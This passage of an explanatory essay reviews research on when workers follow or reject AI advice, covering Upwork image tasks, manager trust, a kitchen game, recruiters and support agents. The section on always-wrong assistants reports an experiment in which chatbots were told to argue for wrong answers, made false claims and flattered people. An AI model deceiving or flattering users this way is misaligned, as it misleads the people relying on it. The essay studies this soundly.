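| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not clearly more accurate. They then rejected more of the AI's corrections and made more mistakes.

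Workers whose AI use was visible did not become better at choosing which corrections to turn down. Almog took the workers whose AI use was hidden and calculated how much the AI would have improved their accuracy if a random 14% of their switches had not taken place. The improvement would have been 20.4 percentage points instead of 23.8. Workers whose AI use was visible improved by 20.3 points, about what they would have gained by rejecting the extra advice at random.

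Workers all had the same information about the AI and were randomly assigned to have their use of it visible or hidden, so distrust or poor understanding of the AI cannot explain the difference between the groups. Workers rejected the AI's answer in 44% of disagreements when their use was visible and in 36% when it was hidden, so visibility accounts for only about 8 of every 44 rejections. The other 36 could have any of the causes that apply when nobody is watching, including distrust and overconfidence. Most of those 36 probably lowered accuracy, since no worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's.

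Almog argues that the effect is likely to be larger in ordinary jobs, where managers care about more than accuracy and employees are less sure how they will be judged. That is plausible, but his instructions drew workers' attention to the evaluator just before they started, which may have strengthened the effect. Employees whose software records their decisions in the background may rarely think about who will read the log.

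### How workers thought they would look

After the task, workers chose the last sentence of a public review on their Upwork profile. The sentence could describe them as hard-working, skilled or confident in their own judgement. Almog told the workers whose AI use was visible that the review would also state whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Of these workers, 25.8% chose the sentence about confidence, compared with 11.9% of the others.

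This suggests they feared that relying on AI would make them seem unsure of themselves. However, the instructions had told them that heavy AI use might worry future employers and that the sentence could help address this, which may have influenced their choice. The sentence about hard work was still the most popular in both groups. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence as the least important of the three qualities to show employers in general, but the most important in work involving AI.

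Almog also tried to reduce the workers' concern by telling half of those whose AI use was visible that the HR specialist had been assured of their strong record on Upwork. This made no detectable difference. Compared with workers whose AI use was hidden, the workers who read this message switched to the AI's answer on a share of images that was 4.6 percentage points lower. For workers whose use was visible but who didn't read the message, the share was 4.0 points lower. Workers often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

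Workers also marked each other down for using AI. Almog asked 93 of the workers who returned for a second job to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing a person's accuracy and AI use. Evaluators were more likely to be paired later with someone they had scored highly, and they earned more if that person did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one more wrong answer did.

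With evaluators like these, a worker could improve her score by giving a worse answer. Almog describes the choice with a model in which each switch has a cost that can be measured in accuracy. For a single image, using his estimate of 0.36, the effect on her score is:

gain from switching = AI's chance of being right − her own chance of being right − 0.36

Suppose the AI has an 85% chance of being right about an image and the worker thinks her own answer has a 60% chance. Switching would raise her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, but she expects to be judged badly for it, and avoiding that matters as much to her as 36 points of accuracy. Her net gain from switching is 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.36 = −0.11, so she does better by keeping her answer, even though she trusts the AI and knows how accurate it is.

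The evaluators may have reasoned that someone who scored 80% with little help was better at the task than someone who needed the AI to reach 80%. But the second job came with the same AI, which was more accurate than any worker alone, so willingness to follow it was itself valuable.

### The same effect without money at stake

Workers on Upwork could lose a better-paid job by making a bad impression. Almog (2025) removed that risk in an earlier online experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. He gave the same kind of image task to 220 Americans, who earned a $5 bonus if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone then had to join a video call of a minute or two to find out whether they had won. Half knew from the start that the researcher on the call would also compare their AI use with the average.

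The researcher's opinion of the participants could not affect their pay. Even so, those who expected the comparison switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others, and got 78.2% of images right, compared with 80.9%. They were also more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 people, compared with 27).

Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points in both experiments, so people may reject good advice to avoid embarrassment even when following it would earn them more. Career concerns could still add to the effect, because the experiments used different people, and facing a stranger on a video call may be more uncomfortable than being scored by a stranger you never meet.

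In the video-call experiment, the whole effect seemed to come from participants who were not white. Almog presented this result as exploratory, and in the Upwork experiment, which had twice as many people, the effect did not clearly differ by ethnicity, gender, education or experience. The earlier pattern may have been due to chance.

### Managers' trust in employees who use AI

Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues ran six studies on the other side of this relationship, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. In the first, 392 managers played a game for real money (Dolan, 2026, *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*).

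The researchers had asked online workers to write a social media post and report how many minutes it took. Managers did not see the post, only whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to check it. A manager earned $1.50 by relying on an honest report, nothing by relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 by checking. To earn the most on average, she should have relied on a report only if she thought it was more than two-thirds likely to be honest.

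Managers had a 68% chance of relying on workers who wrote the post themselves, compared with 24% for those who used AI and 11% for those who plagiarised. Managers who used AI also trusted AI users less. In later studies, the trust penalty stopped being statistically significant only when company policy encouraged AI use. Merely permitting AI use was not enough, according to a Hebrew article about the research (Blizovsky, 2026).

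Some of the managers' suspicion may have been reasonable. A worker whose chatbot wrote the post in seconds has more to gain by exaggerating the time it took than one who spent ten minutes on it. But the managers also rated AI users lower on standard trust questionnaires, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the workers were.

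The game also differs from following a recommendation, because someone who asks a chatbot to write a post hands over most of the work. Almog's workers judged every image themselves before they saw the AI's answer, so the scores they gave each other are more direct evidence that following advice can make a person look worse to others. Almog also cites a study in which doctors thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

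The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments by Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke in which clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed that they used AI. Even people who often used AI themselves reacted this way. These results suggest that employees who worry about being seen to rely on AI often have good reason to.

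### Managers who punish overrides

Managers can also penalise people for ignoring AI. theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management with Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin. One participant decided whether to follow an AI recommendation, and another, acting as manager, then set the first one's bonus. Managers gave smaller bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when overriding it led to a better result. The article gives no figures, so we cannot compare the size of this penalty with the one for using AI.

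The results are compatible because the managers were judging different things. In Meyers and colleagues' game, a manager had to decide whether someone had been honest about her own effort, some of which AI had replaced. In the Frankfurt and Berlin experiment, the managers were judging a decision, and the AI's recommendation gave them an obvious standard to compare it with.

A manager may know that an employee went against a recommendation but not know why. Suppose an AI advises investigating an insurance claim because of a strange invoice. The customer explains the invoice by phone, so the claims handler pays the claim. Her manager sees only that she went against the AI. Even if the claim later proves honest, he may think she took a foolish risk and got lucky.

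The same handler could face both pressures. If she accepts nearly all the AI's recommendations, her manager may wonder what she contributes. But if she overrides one and the case goes wrong, she will find it harder to share the blame. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the records her manager sees. A monthly total of accepted recommendations draws attention to how much she relies on the AI, and a list of individual cases to her overrides. An experiment could test this by giving managers one kind of record or the other.

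Being watched does not always make people follow AI less. Just before an election, judges in the bail study were more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Clinicians at Penda Health acted on more alerts after managers began ranking the clinicians and praising those who used the tool well.

Almog suggests that similar encouragement may explain why, in a study by Grimon and Mills, an algorithm helped American child protection staff make better decisions about whether to send an investigator to a family. Managers had encouraged the staff to consult the algorithm in team meetings, so nobody needed to hide using it. The staff had also learned in training that the algorithm used only information about the family's background, and not what the caller had told them. Because the staff received the encouragement and the training together, it is unclear which helped.

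An employer could also keep individual records of AI use away from the people who decide on pay and promotion. This has the clearest support of the remedies in Almog's experiments, because workers followed the AI more and were more accurate when their use of it was hidden. The people who maintain the system could still study the records for errors.

### A good tip that was hard to use

The workers on Upwork needed only one click to follow the AI. But advice at work is often a general rule that an employee has to apply across a series of decisions, and she may fail to do so even if she wants to.

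In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied this problem with a kitchen management game. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to virtual staff who work at different speeds, and try to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. After two rounds, the chef, the fastest worker, leaves. Players then have four rounds to find a good plan with the sous-chef and the server.

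In an earlier experiment with this game, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri used an algorithm to search previous players' records for the rule that would help most. The algorithm produced the tip "Server should cook twice", which the researchers gave to some of 1,011 new players. Others received the tip that previous players recommended most often, "Server should cook once", and the rest received either a simpler tip or none.

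The algorithm's tip was the most useful. In the last round, 19% of players who received it found the fastest possible solution, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups. But only 24% to 48% of players followed it, while 83% to 88% followed the tip from previous players.

The two tips involved different actions, so this gap does not show that people distrust algorithms. Even without advice, many players would probably have let the server cook once.

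The algorithm's tip looks wrong because the server cooks slowly. One player noted that the server took 12 ticks to cook a burger and the sous-chef took 8. If the server cooks one burger and the sous-chef cooks three, the cooking takes 24 ticks (3 × 8). If they cook two each, it also takes 24 ticks (2 × 12), but the split changes who is free to chop and plate.

A player who organised everything else perfectly could finish in 34 ticks by following the tip, or 35 by letting the server cook once. The tip could therefore save an expert only one tick, and it could slow other players by more than that. One player tried it and took 41 ticks, then went back to letting the server cook once and took 38 in each remaining round. Like the drug that worked only at the higher dose, the tip helped only players who got the next steps right.

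### Reasons for not following the tip

Lee and Sinchaisri analysed what 247 players who received the algorithm's tip wrote about it afterwards. The last column of this table shows whether each reason they gave concerns trust, understanding or neither.

| Reason | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The tip seemed wrong | The server cooks more slowly than the sous-chef | Trust or understanding |
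| Following it went badly | The round took longer than one without the tip | Trust |
| The meaning was unclear | A player wondered whether chopping counted as cooking | Understanding |
| It was hard to fit into a plan | Cooking kept the server from other tasks | Neither |
| It was hard to keep track | A player lost count of how often the server had cooked | Neither |
| It put pay at risk | A player took longer and missed bonuses | Neither |

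Lee and Sinchaisri classify cases where a tip seemed wrong to players as a problem of trust. They could equally be a problem of understanding, since a player who had worked out the cooking times might have accepted the tip without trusting the algorithm any more. Other players trusted the tip without seeing why it was right, including one who treated it as a rule and looked for a plan that fit it.

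Bad results made players trust the tip less, much as seeing a model's mistakes made people in the forecasting experiments less confident in it. But the players' bad results often came from other parts of their plans. When people struggle to carry out good advice, they can therefore conclude that the advice is bad.

The player who was unsure about chopping misunderstood the advice itself, so clearer wording would have helped, but an explanation of how the algorithm found the tip would not have.

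In a follow-up, Lee and Sinchaisri asked 60 new players before each of the last four rounds whether they intended to follow the tip. Their stated intentions had no clear correlation with what they did in the first two of these rounds, and only a weak one in the last two (0.29 and 0.32).

Between 25% and 65% of players agreed that each of the six reasons had held them back. Those who said the tip had led to bad results were less likely to intend to follow it, but only from the second of the four rounds onwards. This fits the idea that experience, rather than initial distrust, put them off. The evidence is tentative, because the players gave their reasons after the game and the researchers tested many correlations in a small group.

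### What a low compliance rate can hide

Players appear in the records as non-compliant whether they thought the tip was nonsense, tried to follow it but lost count, or gave the server more cooking in general without counting. Some players ignored the tip for two rounds and tried it after their own ideas had failed. Of those who at first thought the tip was probably flawed and did not plan to use it, 47% said it had still pointed them to ideas they would not otherwise have had, an influence the compliance rate does not measure.

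An override in company records doesn't necessarily mean that the employee distrusted the advice. She may have been busy, as some of Zara's managers seem to have been, or she may have worried that following it would upset someone. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings of their staff, and a wish to protect working relationships influenced their choices. A manager with that motive may reject a rating she thinks is accurate.

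Asking employees directly is also only a partial solution. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use in a survey because they thought it would look bad. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports that mistrust of an organisation discourages its staff from being open about using AI. Employees who hide their AI use for this reason may still fully trust the AI.

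A company could separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. It could ask staff whether they intend to follow a recommendation and then check whether they did. A large gap would suggest practical difficulties. It could also hide individual AI use from managers for a randomly chosen group. If that group followed more advice than the others, concern about reputation would be part of the cause. If people still reject advice that is clear and easy to carry out when their managers can't see whether they use it, distrust becomes a more likely cause, although they might also be overconfident or know something the AI does not.

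A high compliance rate is just as hard to interpret. In the Frankfurt and Berlin experiment, participants could protect their bonuses by following advice they believed was wrong.

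## Recruiters, support agents and chatbot users who follow AI readily

Some people follow AI so readily that they stop checking it, and a more accurate AI could make this more likely. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each for a software engineering post. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answer for each.

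### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right on about 75%, about 85% or almost all of the applications. The instructions included the AI's accuracy. Recruiters practised on 12 applications, eight of them with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

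| | No AI | AI right on 75% | AI right on 85% | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions right | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score from 1 to 10, allowing for confidence | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed more of its advice than those with the 75% AI, spent 11 seconds less on each application, and made slightly worse decisions. The evidence that their decisions were worse is weak. The difference in the share of right decisions could easily be due to chance, and the only result in favour of the weaker AI is a borderline one, on the score that gives extra credit for being confidently right. Both groups opened about the same number of sections of each application, so the time difference is the only clear sign that the 85% group made less effort.

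Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking an application takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, so checking leaves her with 0.8. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right, following it unchecked is worth only 0.75, so she checks and gets every decision right. If the AI has an 85% chance, following it unchecked is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and gets 15 decisions in 100 wrong. The better AI makes her decisions worse, although she is better off because she saves the effort of checking.

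In this model, distrust can be useful. A recruiter who wrongly believed that the 85%-accurate AI was right only 75% of the time would keep checking, and her employer would get better decisions.

But recruiters in the experiment who worked without AI got only 72% of decisions right, so the AI with 85% accuracy was better than they were. Recruiters who had that AI would have gained about 10 percentage points by following it every time. Judging by the table's figures, for every 100 applications they overrode right advice on about 18 and accepted wrong advice on about 7. Under-reliance therefore caused more of their errors than over-reliance, even though the experiment was designed to study over-reliance. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI rejected 15% of its advice, almost always wrongly, although they were told in the instructions that it was right more than 99% of the time.

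Dell'Acqua concludes that companies may sometimes get better results from a weaker AI, but his figures do not strongly support buying one. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than those working without AI, and were about as accurate as the AI alone. A weaker AI would be worth having only where people who look harder can find something the AI misses.

Experienced recruiters came closest to doing that. They gained more than inexperienced recruiters from the 75% AI and less from the near-perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes both results to their habit of thinking for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but does harm when it is almost always right.

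### How often support agents used suggested replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, 1,636 of whom gained access to an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during chats and linked to technical documents. Agents could use or change its suggestions, or ignore them and type their own replies.

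Support agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more customer problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear change. Agents followed about 38% of the suggestions on average, counting replies they typed themselves that closely matched the AI's. Those with more than a year's experience started by following about 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Both groups followed more suggestions as they used the tool, and the gap closed within about five months.

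Productivity rose by about 10% among the agents who at first followed the fewest suggestions, and by about 25% among those who followed the most. Agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those who found them useful had more reason to do so, so this difference does not prove that following more suggestions caused the larger gain.

The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations, according to a passage from the study quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may distract these agents, or make it tempting to accept a ready-made reply instead of thinking of a better one. In the second case, the agents would resemble the recruiter who stops checking. Accepting ready-made replies could also make later versions of the AI worse, since the company trains them on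 its best agents' conversations.

### Support agents at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger randomised experiment at Alibaba, the online retailer in the box-packing experiment. In January and February 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. An agent could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

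Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, usually without changing it. About 18% never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Use rose during the four weeks, entirely because agents sent more suggestions unedited. Agents used the assistant less when they were handling many chats at once.

Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% and slightly raised customers' ratings. It did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant could offer only solutions that company rules already allowed.

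The effect on ratings depended on how well agents had been doing. The lowest-rated fifth used the assistant in 39.3% of chats, and their average rating rose by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale. The highest-rated fifth used it in 18.3% of chats, and theirs fell by 0.28 points. Slightly more of their customers also came back with the same problem. The AI seemed to harm the agents who used it least, so getting them to use it more might have made the service worse.

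The size of these effects is doubtful. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, so unusually high or low ratings would probably have moved back towards the average without any AI, as with compliance among Zara's managers. Among the lowest-rated agents who got the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, an increase almost exactly equal to the estimated effect. The whole increase could be due to the AI only if similar agents without it hardly improved, which seems unlikely.

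Bad advice does not seem to explain why the best agents did worse. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant made these agents spend about 27% more time on other chats before returning to a customer, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. The assistant also made their replies 9% slower. The agents may have used the time it saved them at the start of one chat to begin another, leaving the first customer waiting. If so, an agent can follow good advice and still give worse service because the tool has changed how she works.

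The experiment also gives a rough measure of whether agents could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The highest-rated agents used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the type of problem they later recorded, and 15.5% of those that did not. For the lowest-rated agents, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%. Both groups were only slightly more likely to use a matching suggestion. Even this small difference may overstate their ability to tell the two apart, because an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may go on to record it, which makes the suggestion count as a match.

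### Assistants that were always wrong

A support agent sees a few lines of suggested text, but chatbot users can question the advice and read the reasons for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop following a chatbot that keeps giving them wrong answers.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one, to build up a good or bad record. Some versions of the experiment also included an AI that was right half the time.

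In the first two experiments, with 251 psychology students, the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation switched to the AI's answer 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, and 61% of the time if they had all been wrong. Students who didn't get this feedback switched about equally often in both cases, 90% of the time after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

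The third experiment was a harder test for the AI. As the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some of the 420 students talked to the AI, while others saw only a one-line message giving its answer. The table shows how often the students gave up their correct answer.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
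|---|---|---|
| Conversation, AI always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, AI always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| One-line answer, AI always right before | 25% | 19% |
| One-line answer, AI always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to be wary of a bad AI. Feedback also seems to have made them more likely to accept a good AI's mistakes, since those who had seen the AI get four questions right were the most likely to accept its first error. Without feedback, the AI's record again made no clear difference.

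Students' opinions of the AI did not match their behaviour. In the second experiment, where they had no feedback, students who talked to the AI that was always wrong followed it as often as students with the reliable one did, although they rated it as wrong somewhat more often (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, though the researchers had expected them to start out cautious and trust it more as it proved reliable. Reliance fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. This fits the forecasting experiments, in which people lost confidence in a model after seeing it err. Chatbot users, like many employees, often get no such feedback.

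These experiments show that conversation alone gives people little protection when an AI is wrong. They do not show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people at work, because the researchers told the AI to persuade and most of the participants were students answering puzzles. The AI models, GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, are also no longer the newest.

### Why conversation can be more persuasive than a score

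Overall, students in the third experiment gave up their right answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a one-line message. Conversation therefore led many people to accept advice they would otherwise have rejected.

One likely reason is that a chatbot can answer objections. A Zara manager who doubted a recommended price, or a radiologist who saw nothing at the marked spot, had no way to ask why. A student who doubted the chatbot could ask, and it would give a reason even for a false answer. When arguing for wrong answers, the AI made false statements in 94% of conversations. People who know little about a subject cannot easily spot such statements and are also the most likely to ask for help.

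Style may also matter, since the AI was more likely to succeed when its first message flattered the participant. Jones and colleagues did not vary flattery at random, so they cannot tell whether flattery persuaded people or the AI flattered people who were already wavering.

The comparison with one-line messages has two weaknesses. The messages gave no reasons, so a written explanation might have been as persuasive as a conversation. The messages were also labelled as coming from an AI assistant, while students in the conversations were told that they were talking to "an advisor".

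Conversation also helped people recognise good advice. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, students without feedback switched to the AI's answer after a conversation in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. After a one-line message, they switched in 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversation made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was much larger for right ones. A true argument may hold up better under questioning, at least when a person already knows something about the subject. When students were unsure of their answer, as in the final round of the first two experiments, the AI was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

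A fourth experiment gave participants recruited online either an AI or a human adviser. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Participants did not know in advance which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly afterwards. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used more mathematics, so the AI may have been more persuasive because its arguments were better.

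### What reviews of many experiments found

People's willingness to accept AI varies too much between tasks for any single experiment to show whether they generally resist it. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and identify what changes it. One of the largest, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan (2025).

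In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu says that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to take account of anyone's individual circumstances. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. This explains why someone might accept an AI's forecast of share prices but reject its diagnosis of her own illness, even if she believes the diagnosis is more accurate than a doctor's.

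The first condition is about trust in the AI's ability. The second is about whether the AI suits a person's own case, which she can doubt even if she thinks it is very accurate on average. Employees often make a similar objection when they say that a shop, patient or defendant is unusual. They are sometimes right, as the better judges were when they considered facts missing from the risk score. But most of the studies compare people's reactions to an AI and to a human, whereas an employee usually has to choose between the AI's advice and her own opinion.

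Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in experiments on how consumers respond to AI. They found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual responses. If one person considered a product or service involving AI and another considered the human alternative, the second would respond more favourably about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Zehnle and colleagues add that the result depends on what researchers call the AI and what it does, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers set up their experiments.

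*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a third meta-analysis, covers more than 119,000 people and also finds that acceptance depends on features of the AI, including its capability and role. None of the three supports the idea that people have a dislike of AI strong and general enough to explain low compliance in every workplace.

An older review looked for causes instead of an average. In 2020, Burton, Stein and Jensen examined 61 articles on why people reject algorithms and grouped the causes under five headings. Most of them match cases from the workplaces and experiments already described:

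- **Mistaken expectations.** People expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect, or do not know how to use its advice. Participants in the forecasting experiments lost confidence in a model that was still better than they were.
- **Lack of control.** More people chose the forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.
- **Weak incentives.** Following good advice may bring an employee no reward, or may cost her something, as it did the Upwork workers whose colleagues marked them down for using AI.
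- **Poor fit with how people think.** The advice may arrive in a form that people cannot easily combine with their own reasoning, like a bone age in months for radiologists who use yearly pictures.
- **Different ideas of a good decision.** Zara's managers wanted to clear their stock, while the pricing tool maximised revenue.

Low trust and poor understanding fall mostly under the first heading, and misunderstanding a system's aim can also contribute to the last.

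### People who know less about AI can be keener to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, even though they thought it was less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did. The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works, and that this awe makes them want to use it. The finding suggests that poor understanding does not generally make people reject AI.

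The international survey by Gillespie and colleagues seems to contradict this, because employees with more AI knowledge and training reported more trust in AI. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they knew, and those who like using AI may overrate their knowledge. The two studies also measured different attitudes, since a person can be eager to try a tool without thinking it very reliable.

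Neither study recorded whether people followed a particular recommendation, so the literacy result does not rule out that Zara's managers or Penda's clinicians rejected advice because they misunderstood it. It does count against the broader claim that poor understanding lowers reliance. Someone who thinks a pricing tool is meant to clear stock will reject too many of its prices, while someone who thinks a chatbot knows everything will accept too many of its answers. Both have a perception gap, and learning more about the system should make the first person rely on it more and the second rely on it less.

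Teaching people about a system can therefore improve their decisions without making them like it more. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, asked online workers to adjust a computer's sales forecasts for Walmart. Some could see how the forecast combined a trend, weekly and yearly patterns, and special events. They made fewer harmful changes than people who saw only the final forecast. People using a third version, which let them adjust each part of the forecast separately, made the most harmful changes. Satisfaction was highest with the version that showed only the final forecast.

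### What happens when a company raises trust in general

Suppose an employer persuades its staff to trust an AI more but doesn't help them judge when it is right. They used to switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements and now do so in 80%, whether its advice is good or bad. Over 100 disagreements in which either the AI or the employee is right, the number of correct final answers depends on how often the AI is right.

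| | AI right in 70 of 100 disagreements | AI right in 40 of 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Extra right advice accepted | 28 | 16 |
| Extra wrong advice accepted | 12 | 24 |
| Change in right decisions | +16 | −8 |

In the first case the campaign is worthwhile, although it adds 12 cases of over-reliance while removing 28 of under-reliance. In the second it does more harm than good. The same workforce could easily face both cases, for example if the AI is good at pricing jackets and poor at pricing scarves. Average compliance would rise by the same amount for both products, so the company could not tell from it that the campaign was making scarf pricing worse.

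The calculation assumes that employees keep judging cases as carefully as before. If they respond like the recruiters with the 85% AI, who spent less time on each application, their own answers may get worse. They would then notice fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the 12 extra errors in the first case would be an underestimate.

Trust that an AI has earned can cause the same problem. The students most likely to give up a right answer were those who had seen the chatbot get four questions right in a row. Their trust was reasonable, but they couldn't tell from the chatbot's record whether its fifth answer was wrong. They needed a way to check it, or a warning that the AI was weak on that type of question, like the accuracy figures that Behzad and colleagues tested.

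An employer can find out whether its staff are rejecting the AI's good advice or accepting its bad advice by mixing in old cases whose answers it already knows, including some where the AI was wrong. If training leads staff to accept more of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice, they have become better at using the AI rather than just more trusting of it.
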